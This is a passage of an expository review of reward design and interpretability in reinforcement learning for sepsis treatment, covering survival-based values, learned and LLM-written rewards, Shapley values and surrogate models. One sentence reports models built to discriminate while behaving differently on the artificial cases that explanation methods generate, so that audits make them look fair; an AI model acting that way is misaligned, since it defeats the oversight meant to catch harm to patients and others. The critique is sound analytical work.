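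Nanayakkara's follow-up offers some further evidence. It replaces the sum of rewards with the probability of surviving the intensive care stay, which it computes one hour at a time:

$$Q_S(s,a)=\big(1-h(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q_S(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $h(s,a)$ is the hazard, the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ will die within the next hour. A separate network estimates it. $Q_S$ is 1 at release and 0 at death. The program therefore has information about risk at every step, as it does with the map, but all survivors get the same final value. Its policy advised no treatment in 59.89% of states, close to the 65% with terminal rewards and far from the results with the altered survivor reward. This fits the explanation above, although the comparison between the two training methods is indirect.

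Chance may also have contributed. In the follow-up, the recommended policies varied from one pass through the training data to the next, and Nanayakkara averaged three saved versions of each network to get the published results. According to the 2021 paper, the estimated values of the nine actions lie close together in healthier states, because a poor choice can be corrected an hour later. A small error in the network, or a reward of a few hundredths, can therefore change which action ranks highest. The shaping theorem applies to the exact best policy, which a network trained for a limited time on a fixed set of records only approximates.

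Two more training runs would help distinguish between these explanations. One would use the altered survivor reward with no intermediate reward, and the other would use the first intermediate reward with the original ±15. Repeating each run from several random starting points would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The match with the clinicians' 27.8% is also weaker evidence than it looks. A policy could leave the same share of states untreated as the doctors do but withhold treatment from entirely different patients. Doctors also sometimes withhold treatment because the family has decided to stop it, and the 2021 paper points out that the training data don't record those decisions.

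### A clinical meaning for the total

A doctor can understand the probability of surviving the stay without further explanation, unlike a sum of discounted distances. For example, they could directly compare an 82% chance of survival with norepinephrine to 79% without it. The follow-up thus explains the return, which the policy maximises, rather than the reward.

The figures can be read that way only if the hazards are accurate. Just 0.07% of the hourly states in the data were deaths, so Nanayakkara trained the hazard network on a much higher proportion of them. Patients who died appeared more often in training, and half of the states drawn from them were their last. This helps the network recognise dying patients, but it also tends to make the network overestimate how common death is, and the paper describes no correction. These errors compound over time. An hourly hazard of 1% implies a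 79% chance of surviving 24 hours, while a hazard of 3% implies 48%. The order of the treatments may still be right, but the percentages could mislead a doctor who took them literally.

The values behaved more sensibly than those from terminal rewards. With terminal rewards, the median value for dying patients in their last 24 hours was still above 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1, wrongly suggesting that most would recover. The survival values clearly separated patients who died from those who survived, but Nanayakkara does not claim that the resulting treatment is better.

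### Severity rewards after 2022

Hand-written scores remain common. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reuses the SOFA-and-lactate formula with its original constants and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines, which is two thirds of the penalty for a death. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* uses a smoothed version of SOFA with a deduction for vasopressors, and cites SOFA's clinical interpretability as one reason.

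Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, keep the idea of rewarding movement towards health but build the measure of health from named quantities. A large language model selects the measurements, clinicians check them, and the model then writes the formula as computer code. The reward is

$$R=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

$$\Phi(s_t,t)=\delta(t)\sum_f\omega_f\,S_f\,U_f$$

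For each measurement $f$, $S_f$ scores how close it is to a healthy value, $\omega_f$ is its weight, and $U_f$ shrinks as the reading gets older. The factor $\delta(t)$ reduces the whole sum as the stay goes on, and $C(a_t)$ is a penalty for the treatment. Apart from that penalty, each reward splits into one part per measurement, such as blood pressure or creatinine, so a doctor can see how much each contributed.

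The factor $U_f$ discounts the old readings that distort the learned map, but it can also raise the reward when the patient's condition has not changed. Suppose a measurement with a weight of 1 is perfectly healthy, and its last reading is old enough to count half. When a new test gives the same result, $U_f$ returns to 1 and the reward rises by about 0.5.

Xu and colleagues also claim that the decay forces the program to stabilise patients early. But over a stay of fixed length, the terms in $\Phi$ cancel as they do in shaping, so only the patient's condition at the start and the end counts, not how soon the improvement came. If $\delta$ has fallen almost to zero by the end, the final condition hardly counts either. The policy can then influence little except the treatment penalty, which it minimises by giving no treatment. Xu and colleagues don't train with a survival reward, which would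 counteract this. Their training method for the sepsis task keeps policies close to what clinicians did, which may have hidden the problem.

On 7,501 sepsis patients, the readable reward did about as well as SOFA alone. Among survivors, policies trained on it matched the clinicians' choice of both fluid and vasopressor in 27.7% of steps, compared with 27.5% for the SOFA-only reward. The off-policy estimates were −12.37 and −13.12, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. Those estimates also rely on a reward that another language model wrote, so they measure agreement with that reward's definition of good care.

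*Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), again co-written by Clermont, presents an hourly severity score that is a more direct successor to the learned map. A network learns the score from whole stays ranked by outcome. Zhu and colleagues suggest using it as a reward but haven't tried this. They tested its stability using 29,116 patients from MIMIC-IV and 7,691 from Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

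Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in MIMIC-IV and 0.79 at Emory. Models from different hospitals agreed less, at 0.56 and 0.63. Agreement within a single patient's stay matters more for a reward, which depends on whether one hour was better than the one before. When Zhu and colleagues scored the same patient with the averaged models from each hospital, the median correlation across the patient's hours was 0.54 in MIMIC-IV and 0.59 at Emory, compared with 0.92 and 0.90 between two halves of one hospital's models. The correlation between hospitals was negative for 14.2% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 12.7% of the Emory patients, so a treatment that earned reward under one hospital's score would often have lost it under the other's.

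Zhu and colleagues also compared changes in the score with changes in measurements such as lactate and creatinine. The score followed lactate most closely in patients whose lactate was already high, where the correlation reached 0.55. The correlation with creatinine was weakest in the patients with the worst kidney function. It was 0.09 in patients with a starting value below 1.2 mg/dL, 0.19 in those between 1.2 and 2.0, and 0.06 in those above 2.0. Zhu and colleagues point out that the network can't distinguish an untreated patient with high creatinine from one already on dialysis, because its inputs don't include organ support. If the score were used as a reward, a program would gain almost nothing from improving kidney function in the patients who most need it.

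## Reward networks trained on comparisons of patient courses

A researcher must decide what counts as severe before training a network to score severity. Comparing two finished hospital stays is easier than making that decision. A doctor who couldn't write a formula for good sepsis care can usually tell which of two patients had the better course, and a network can learn a reward from many such judgements. The difficulty is that the reward has to score every few hours of a stay, using judgements that each cover a whole stay.

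### From one judgement to a reward for every step

Let $r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward that a network gives to one step of care, and let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the sum of these rewards over a patient's course $\tau$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two sums into the probability that course $i$ is the better one:

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j))}}$$

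Suppose the network assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 to patient A's three steps, and 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6 to patient B's. The totals are 1.3 and −0.7, so the model gives A an 88% chance of having had the better course. If the doctor preferred A, the loss is $-\log 0.88=0.13$ and training hardly changes the network. If the doctor preferred B, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the network to raise B's total relative to A's.

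### Discharge summaries as the source of the judgements

Collecting thousands of comparisons from doctors is expensive. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its comparisons from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The cohort has 25,370 sepsis stays from MIMIC-IV, of which 3,877 ended in death. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each stay from its summary.

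| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden or early collapse, possibly avoidable |
| 2 | Death after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or a course close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Most stays received a 4 or 5. The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. In every pair, the stay with the higher grade counts as the better one, and the loss is

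$$\Delta\,\eta_i\eta_j\,\log\!\Big(1+e^{\,m_0+\alpha\Delta-(R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j))}\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the grades and $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$ are the two relevance ratings. The constants $m_0$ and $\alpha$ set how far apart the totals should be. Take the difference of 2.0 from the example, relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.5 for both constants. If the grades are 5 and 4, the loss is 0.23. If they are 5 and 2, it is 1.50, because the pair counts three times as much and the totals should lie further apart. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with very different outcomes, many of which compare a survivor with a patient who died.

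The reward network receives 48 clinical variables for each four-hour window, along with the fluid and vasopressor levels, each of which has five possible values. Its records cover at most 72 hours around the diagnosis, but the grade covers the whole stay. If a patient recovers from sepsis in three days and dies of a stroke two weeks later, the stay gets a low grade, and the network has to fit that grade using data from the first days. The relevance rating should reduce the influence of such a case but might not eliminate it.

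The order of the two lowest grades also affects the reward. The instructions to the language model associate grade 2 with patients who were already frail or had metastatic cancer, and grade 1 with unexpected collapse. The 48 variables include age and a score for chronic illness, so a network can rank grade 2 above grade 1 by giving dying patients more reward if they are old and chronically ill, regardless of how well they were treated.

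Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries using the same scheme. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. The model and a clinician gave the same grade 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed 74% of the time. Agreement on relevance was lower, with kappas of 0.661 and 0.684 respectively. The model can evidently grade summaries about as consistently as doctors can. But weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements most, and these are easier to avoid because a summary usually makes it obvious whether the patient died. The clinicians also read only the summaries, so they couldn't check whether the summaries described the care accurately.

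### What the reward correlates with

On test patients, the average reward per step had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the grade. Tan and colleagues also compared the total reward for each stay with several outcomes, including organ-support-free days and a discharge score. Organ-support-free days are the days in the first week on which a patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home.

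| Reward | Organ-support-free days | Death in hospital | Average vasopressor level | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from grades | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate, plus survival | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Learned from shuffled grades | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The learned reward's correlation of −0.57 with death is close to the strongest possible. When a share $p$ of patients die, the rank correlation between death and a score without ties can't exceed $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$ in size, which is about 0.62 for this cohort. Even the two rewards that include the death itself barely exceed that limit. By this arithmetic, the learned reward ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died about 95% of the time, which is surprisingly good for a network that receives at most three days of data and no outcome.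 The article doesn't discuss this result or specify whether the correlations include patients used in training.

Some of the other correlations are partly due to overlap between the models' inputs and the outcome measures. The language model had access to each patient's discharge destination, and the discharge score ranks the same destinations. The reward network receives the vasopressor level and ventilator status, which both help determine organ-support-free days.

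As a control, Tan and colleagues randomly reassigned the grades among patients and retrained the network. The correlations nearly vanished, so the training procedure alone doesn't produce them. This control can't show how much the grades add beyond whether each patient survived, because shuffling destroys that information too. A stricter version would shuffle grades 3 to 5 among the survivors and grades 1 and 2 among the patients who died. If the correlations with recovery then fell to the level of the survival-only reward, the finer grades would account for the difference.

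The researchers tested the method externally on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. Those records lack four of the variables, including the prothrombin time and the score for chronic illness, so they trained a second reward network on the shared variables and applied it without further adjustment. Its total reward correlated at 0.74 with organ-support-free days and at −0.69 with death. This is good evidence that the method transfers between hospitals, but weaker evidence about the original network, which was not tested in Amsterdam. An explanation of one network needn't hold for the other.

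### Agreement with the resulting policy

Tan and colleagues then trained a treatment policy on the reward and measured how far clinicians' doses were from the policy's recommendations. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer organ-support-free days, compared with 0.64 fewer for a policy trained on the SOFA-and-lactate reward. The associations with death were nearly the same for both policies. Tan and colleagues don't claim that these associations are effects, and they acknowledge that confounding may remain.

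Their own random policy shows how serious that confounding could be. Disagreement with it was associated with better outcomes (0.21 more organ-support-free days and about four hours less until shock resolved). Nobody followed the random recommendations, so they can't have affected outcomes, and the doses patients received must explain the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 4, a patient who receives no drug is on average 2 levels away from a random recommendation, while a patient at level 2 is only 1.2 levels away. The patients whose doses differ most from the random policy therefore include all those who needed no drugs, who tend to do well.

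A policy that usually recommends low doses benefits from the opposite pattern. Heavily treated patients receive doses far from those it recommends, and they tend to do badly because they are very ill. The analysis adjusts for severity at the start of the record, but not for patients who get worse later and then receive more drugs.

### Written reasons, imitation forests and dose surfaces

The study offers three kinds of explanation, each of something different. The most readable are the language model's short justifications for its grades. In the published example, a patient with low blood pressure came off norepinephrine quickly, received two coronary stents and went home. The grade was 4, and the justification cites the rapid weaning and the successful stents.

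That sentence concerns the grade. The reward network never receives it, and stents aren't among the 48 variables or the treatments. The network has to assign the credit for stents to one of its inputs, perhaps the blood pressure or the falling vasopressor dose. The justification may not fully explain the grade either. The instructions put the grade on the first line and the reason on the second, so the model writes the reason after choosing the grade. They also limit the reason to one dominant factor and forbid hedging, which makes a close decision look clear.

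The feature-importance analysis examines the policy indirectly. Tan and colleagues trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict the policy's fluid and vasopressor choices, then scrambled one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Urine output, the SOFA score and the time since sepsis began were among the most important inputs, and forests trained to predict the clinicians' choices gave similar results. Since the clinicians' choices don't depend on the learned reward, this ranking can't show what the reward contains. The article doesn't report how often the forests reproduced the policy's choices. Tan and colleagues interpret the ranking as evidence that the policy relies on meaningful physiology rather than spurious correlations, but time since onset isn't physiology, and an input can be important to a prediction because of a spurious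 correlation.

Only the dose surfaces come from the reward network itself. They are grids of the expected reward for each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, with one grid each for patients with SOFA scores below 5, from 5 to 15, and above 15. In the mildest group, higher doses of either treatment lower the expected reward. In the most severe group, moderate doses have a higher expected reward than minimal ones. Tan and colleagues consider this a plausible trade-off between benefit and burden.

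Averages over such broad groups can hide opposite effects. Suppose extra fluid raises the reward by 0.3 for dehydrated patients and lowers it by 0.3 for patients with heart failure. If the group contains equal numbers of both, the surface is flat, and a doctor would wrongly conclude that fluid doesn't affect the reward. A surface also covers only one step, so its highest point isn't necessarily the dose the policy would recommend.

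### A dose surface when sicker patients receive more drugs

Even a surface for one patient would be hard to interpret, because doctors give more drugs to patients they expect to do badly. For example, 200 hypothetical patients could have identical values for all 48 variables, though half have a perforated bowel that the surgeon has seen on a scan.

| | High dose | Low dose | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
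| Perforated bowel | 80 patients | 20 patients | 30% |
| No perforation | 20 patients | 80 patients | 90% |

In this example, the dose doesn't affect anyone's outcome, yet 42% of the patients on the high dose do well, compared with 78% of those on the low dose. A network trained on comparisons between these patients will learn to penalise the high dose. It would do so even if the high dose raised everyone's chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, because the figures would then be 52% and 78%.

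The penalty on high doses in mildly ill patients may have arisen in this way. Few patients can fall in that part of the grid. The top vasopressor level starts at about 40 micrograms per kilogram over four hours, or 0.17 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In the original SOFA score, norepinephrine at that rate alone earns 4 points, so a patient with a total below 5 must have no other failing organ, unless the drug has only just been started. The network therefore has to extrapolate for most mildly ill patients.

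In the most severe group, the bias can run in the opposite direction. A patient with SOFA above 15 may receive almost no treatment because the family has chosen comfort care. Minimal doses would then look harmful because they are common among patients whose care no longer aims to keep them alive.

The surfaces therefore show accurately how the network's reward changes when only the dose changes, but they don't show what would happen to a patient who received a given dose. A doctor could use them to find suspicious preferences in the reward, but a doctor who used them to choose a dose would be mistaking a pattern in past prescribing for a drug effect.

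### Why the comparisons don't settle the hourly rewards

A doctor could not learn from any of these explanations why the network assigned a particular reward to the man with pneumonia at hour 8. Running the network on his 48 values would give the number, but the comparisons used to train the network do not fully determine it.

Comparisons of patient courses constrain only the courses' total rewards. Adding 0.5 to every patient's reward in the first window after sepsis begins and subtracting 0.5 in the next doesn't change the total for any course that includes both windows, so all comparisons between such courses come out the same. The network could learn these shifted rewards because time since onset is one of its inputs. Read hour by hour, they would look very different from the original rewards, with a success in the first window and a setback in the second.

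Training includes a small penalty on the square of each reward, which favours the most even of these versions. Rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 have the same total as 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, but their squares add up to 0.48 instead of 0.72. A doctor who saw steady rewards might think that the patient had improved steadily, when the penalty had smoothed the rewards.

Tan and colleagues also transform the rewards before training the policy. They cut off the most extreme 1% at each end, divide by a constant $c$ and apply the tanh function, which they describe as preserving the relative order. Tanh preserves the order of single-step rewards but can change the order of totals. With $c=1$, a course with rewards of 3 and 0 has a total of 3 and ranks above a course with rewards of 1 and 1, which has a total of 2. After the tanh, the totals are 1.00 and 1.52, so the second course ranks higher. The article gives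 no value for $c$, so readers can't tell how often this happened. Anyone explaining the reward should specify which version they are describing, since only the transformed one was used to train the policy.

### medR: a reward written as code

The reward in Xu and colleagues' medR is a short program that scores named measurements, not a network. They call the three components of its formula *survival* (closeness to healthy values, whether or not the patient lives), *confidence* (the reduced weight given to old readings) and *competence* (the penalty for treatment).

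To choose the measurements, the program gives the language model each candidate's average, spread, frequency of missing values, and correlations with death and with treatment. The model picks seven and gives a one-sentence reason for each. The program repeats this several times and keeps the measurements that appear in at least 60% of the lists. For sepsis, these were the SOFA score, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure and heart rate. The prompt excludes stand-ins for treatment, but the SOFA score is partly based on vasopressor use. Xu and colleagues don't report how many clinicians checked the choices and reasons, or what they changed.

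The language model then writes 20 candidate rewards, and an algorithm selects one that does well on three tests. The survival test compares each patient's total reward with a measure of how well the patient did. Part of this measure gives credit only while SOFA stays within 2 points of its starting value in either direction, although Xu and colleagues describe it as tracking rises in SOFA. A patient who improves from 10 to 4 therefore loses that credit, as does one who deteriorates from 4 to 10.

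The article prints a sample reward for sepsis, so readers can test the claim that such rewards are interpretable. Parts of it are easy to put into clinical terms, and they are more direct than any explanation of a reward network in this field. The score for blood pressure is highest at 75 mmHg and falls on both sides. Lactate gets the full score up to 1.6 mmol/L, and the score halves with every further 1.4 mmol/L. The man with pneumonia would score 0.77 for pressure and 0.51 for lactate at hour 0, and 1.00 and 0.65 at hour 12.

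Other parts of the reward don't match their descriptions. According to a comment in the code, the score drops steeply when urine output is below 40 ml. But the code first rescales urine output over a range from −3,000 to 4,400 ml, so the drop is small. A patient who produces no urine, a sign of kidney failure, scores 0.94, compared with 1 for a patient who produces 40 ml.

The code also departs from the published formula by giving credit for how fresh the readings are, which makes up a third of the health score. If all six readings are six hours old and new tests give identical results, the health score rises by 0.21 before the time decay. Lowering lactate from 4 to normal, with fresh readings throughout, raises it by only 0.04. The policy can't exploit this because it doesn't order tests, but the reward for a dose depends partly on when the laboratory last reported.

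The penalty for treatment is large. The health score can rise by at most 1 over the whole stay, while the lowest vasopressor level subtracts 0.0625 from the reward every hour. Before discounting, sixteen hours at that level cancel out an improvement from the worst possible health to the best. A doctor could reasonably reject the reward for that alone. The sample also uses two names that it never defines, so it can't run as printed, and the version that trained the policies must have been different.

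These faults support one part of the interpretability claim, because anyone with the code and a calculator can find them, whereas a similar fault in Tan and colleagues' network could go unnoticed. But reading the names and comments in the code isn't enough, since a clinician who approved "urine output, higher is better" would have approved a term that barely responds to urine output. Reviewers also have to check what the code computes for real patients, for example by scoring a few familiar cases by hand.

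### Whose preferences count

Both methods contain value judgements made without patients' input. Tan and colleagues' grading instructions steer the language model towards a 3 when a patient leaves for hospice or declines further escalation of treatment, even if the patient wanted that. Someone who examined only the trained reward network would not find this rule.

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, propose making such conflicts explicit. Their model predicts an outcome such as whether a patient will take a medicine, once from a description written from the community's point of view and once from a physician's. A single weight $\alpha$ mixes the two results:

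$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{community}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{physician}$$

So far this has only been simulated, with 10,000 artificial cases. The model doesn't score patient states or choose treatments, so it isn't a reward for sepsis care. The simulated community gives feedback on every case but makes random errors, while the simulated physicians comment on few cases and are biased towards predicting that patients will take their medicine. The model learns $\alpha$ from how well its predictions agree with both groups. The weight shifted towards the physicians when the community made more random errors, and towards the community when the physicians were more biased.

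The meaning of $\alpha$ is less obvious than its value. When neither group's feedback had been degraded, the learned $\alpha$ rose close to 1, giving almost all the weight to the community. Yet in Templin and colleagues' tests with fixed weights, predictions of the true outcome were best with $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6. A learned $\alpha$ of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that the community was right 95% of the time, or that anyone decided its wishes should count for that much. If a hospital wanted the weight to express such a decision, people would have to choose it.

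## Why interactions between features resist translation

The medR reward is easy to check because it is mostly a sum. Each measurement has its own score, so a doctor can question the score for lactate without thinking about blood pressure. In a neural network, the effect of each measurement can depend on all the others, so a statement such as "low blood pressure lowers the reward by 1 point" may hold for some patients but not others.

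### Additive functions and interactions

A function is *additive* if it is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, like Chang and colleagues' sum of 29 curves. An *interaction* is a departure from this form, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. To test two features for an interaction, keep everything else fixed and compare four outputs:

$$\Delta=\big[f(a',b')-f(a,b')\big]-\big[f(a',b)-f(a,b)\big]$$

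The first bracket is the effect of moving the first feature from $a$ to $a'$ when the second feature is at $b'$, and the other bracket is the effect of the same move when the second feature is at $b$. In an additive function the two effects are always equal, so $\Delta$ is zero.

Take a mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg. A patient who holds that pressure without vasopressors is in much better condition than one who needs a high dose to reach it. An invented reward for the patient's condition could look like this:

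| | No vasopressor | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure 65** | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| **Pressure 80** | 0 | −0.7 |

Raising the pressure from 65 to 80 adds 0.8 to the reward on a high dose of the drug and 0.2 without the drug, so $\Delta$, the difference between the two effects, is 0.6. How much a pressure of 65 lowers the reward therefore depends on the dose.

Doctors already use a score in which mean arterial pressure and vasopressor dose interact. The original SOFA score gives 1 point for a pressure of 65 mmHg without vasopressors and none for 80 mmHg, but 4 points for a high dose of norepinephrine at either pressure. Doctors can follow this rule because it fits in one sentence. An interaction can therefore be translated into clinical terms, but a network is difficult to translate because it can contain a great many interactions, none of them written out explicitly.

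Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. Suppose the risk of death is 10% with neither of two problems, 20% with only one and 36% with both. In percentage points there is an interaction, because each problem alone adds 10 but the two together add 26. In log-odds there is no interaction, because each problem alone adds 0.81 and the two together add 1.62.

### Splitting the credit for a joint effect

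The most popular way to explain a single output is to give each feature a share of it. *Shapley values* do this with a rule from game theory, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out and criticise. Start from a reference patient, switch the features to the real patient's values one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the output. Then average over every possible order:

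$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those features have their real values.

Consider a toy reward in which low pressure costs 1, high lactate costs 1 and both together cost 4. The reference patient has neither problem. For a patient with low pressure alone, the pressure gets the whole cost of 1. For a patient with both problems, there are two orders:

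| Order | Cost credited to pressure | Cost credited to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 1 | 3 |
| Lactate first | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2** | **2** |

The share for low pressure rises from 1 to 2, though both patients have the same pressure. A doctor who compares the two explanations could easily conclude that the second patient's pressure is worse.

The shares also hide the joint effect. An additive reward in which each problem lowers the reward by 2 would give the same explanation for this patient. But a doctor choosing what to treat first would want to know how much correcting the pressure alone recovers, which is 3 points under the toy reward and only 2 under the additive one.

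The shares also depend on the reference, which in many methods is the average output over all patients. With that reference, if the four combinations of pressure and lactate are equally common, the share for low pressure becomes 0.75 when lactate is normal and 1.25 when it is high. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they are measured against different references.

A second toy reward depends on whether the treatment matches the patient's blood pressure. Let $p$ be +1 if the pressure is low and −1 if it is normal, and let $d$ be +1 if the patient receives a vasopressor and −1 if not. The reward is $p\times d$, which is +1 for a treated patient with low pressure or an untreated patient with normal pressure, and −1 for the two mismatches. If all four cases are equally common, the average reward is zero for both treated and untreated patients. It is also zero for both pressure levels. A chart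 of average effects would show two flat lines, even though the two features together fully determine the reward.

Shapley values assign each feature half of the output, +0.5 when the treatment fits and −0.5 when it doesn't. But "vasopressor +0.5" for one patient and "vasopressor −0.5" for another are a poor substitute for the rule "give the drug when the pressure is low". Kumar and colleagues show that the output is split equally for any product of independent features that average zero, even if one feature has a far larger value than the rest.

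*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example where equal shares mislead about what to change. The function is $X_1+2X_2X_3$, each feature averages zero, and each equals 1 in the case being explained. All three features get a share of 1, but setting $X_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero lowers it by 2.

A feature's share also doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues use the function $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. At $x=1$ the share is +2, but the function is at its peak, so raising or lowering $x$ would reduce the output. The blood pressure score in the medR sample has the same shape.

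These problems don't arise in a weighted sum of independent features. With the average as reference, each feature's share is its weight times its distance from the average, which is what most people expect it to mean. The problems come from interactions and curved relationships, which are the usual reasons for using a network. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, go further and argue that for some classifiers, Shapley values rank provably irrelevant features above relevant ones. Their argument doesn't establish how often this happens in models trained on patient data.

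### Counting what a full account would need

One could report the interactions themselves instead of splitting them up. The severity map has 27 inputs, and many sepsis studies use 48.

| Inputs | Pairs | Triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 351 | 2,925 | about 134 million |
| 48 | 1,128 | 17,296 | about 281 trillion |

A doctor would need almost 19 hours to review every pair of the 48 inputs at one minute per pair. There are almost as many triples of inputs as patients in the MIMIC-III sepsis cohort, so the records can't support a separate estimate for each triple. A dose surface shows only one pair, fluid and vasopressor, and averages out everything else.

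Most of these interactions may be close to zero in any particular network. That is the best hope for a short explanation, but writing one still requires finding the interactions that are not close to zero.

### Patients who could not exist

Computing $v(S)$ means filling in the features outside $S$, usually with values from other patients. When measurements are related, this creates impossible patients. For example, the severity map's inputs include both the total SOFA score and several organ scores. If a patient with a total of 3 is assigned another patient's kidney score of 4, one part of the score exceeds the total. Similarly, replacing only the dose with zero for the patient at 65 mmHg on a high dose creates a patient who maintains the same pressure without vasopressors but still has the maximum circulation score for using them. The training data contain no such patients, so the network's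 output for them is close to arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines a problem with importance tests that shuffle one feature across the whole dataset. If two features are strongly correlated, the real data lie near a diagonal when plotted, but the shuffled data fill the whole square. Random forests and neural networks must then extrapolate to corners that contain no real data, and the tests exaggerate the importance of correlated features. Tan and colleagues' ranking of inputs is open to the same objection because they scrambled one input at a time.

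Someone could also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial cases that an explanation method generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

The alternative is to fill in only values that are consistent with the patient's other measurements. This requires a model of how the measurements vary together, for every possible subset of them. It can also give credit to a feature that the network ignores, because that feature helps predict one that the network uses.

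Recording a measurement twice changes the shares, even though the reward and the patient stay the same. Suppose the record contains the blood pressure from both a cuff and an arterial line, and the two always agree. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas for this case, lactate's share of the toy reward rises from 2 to 2.33. Each pressure reading gets 0.83, so their combined share falls from 2 to 1.67.

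*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffling, which keeps the artificial cases closer to the data, and reports that it finds the variables that matter much better. One version provably preserves the distribution of the data if the features follow a *Gaussian copula*, a model in which they are jointly normal after rescaling. Vasopressor doses are zero for many patients and otherwise depend on blood pressure, so that assumption would need checking before anyone relied on it in intensive care.

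### Surrogates that are right for the wrong reasons

A *surrogate model* avoids splitting credit among features by imitating the network in a simpler form, such as a short list of rules. Researchers usually measure its fidelity on recorded patients, but a surrogate can closely match the network's outputs for those patients and still explain the network incorrectly.

Suppose a reward network deducts 1 for low pressure and ignores vasopressors. Its surrogate deducts 1 for vasopressors and ignores pressure. In 1,000 recorded states, the two features usually occur together:

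| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| **Low pressure** | 450 | 50 |
| **Normal pressure** | 50 | 450 |

The surrogate matches the network in 900 states, a fidelity of 90%, but it is wrong in all of the other 100, which are the informative ones. A doctor who used it to find out whether the reward discourages starting the drug at a pressure of 60 would get the wrong answer. Its fidelity will also drop under a policy that treats differently from the clinicians, because more patients will enter such states. The tree that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez fitted to their unrestricted reward had such a large error that nobody would have trusted it, but a doctor who sees a fidelity of 90% has no such reason to distrust the surrogate.

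Good predictions are even weaker evidence. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicts length of stay from 217 variables, using data on 21,023 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III. A thousand small trees reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.32 on test patients. Ten rules extracted from those trees reached 0.31, compared with 0.21 for a single decision tree and 0.19 for a sparse linear model.

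A hospital that needs predictions could replace the thousand trees with the ten rules. Using the rules to explain the trees requires a further test, because both figures measure how well predictions agree with the actual length of stay, not how well the rules agree with the trees. Two sets of predictions that explain 31% and 32% of the variance could in principle have a correlation as low as −0.37. Rules derived from the trees will match them far more closely than that, but only a direct comparison can show how closely.

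### Measurements that stand in for care already given

A faithful explanation can still mislead a doctor if the network has learned the effect of treatment as a property of the patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a classic case from the mid-1990s, when a project trained several kinds of model to predict deaths from pneumonia. One of them learned readable rules, including that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Using this rule to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

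The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC (the AUROC of earlier sections) of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar problems the networks contained.

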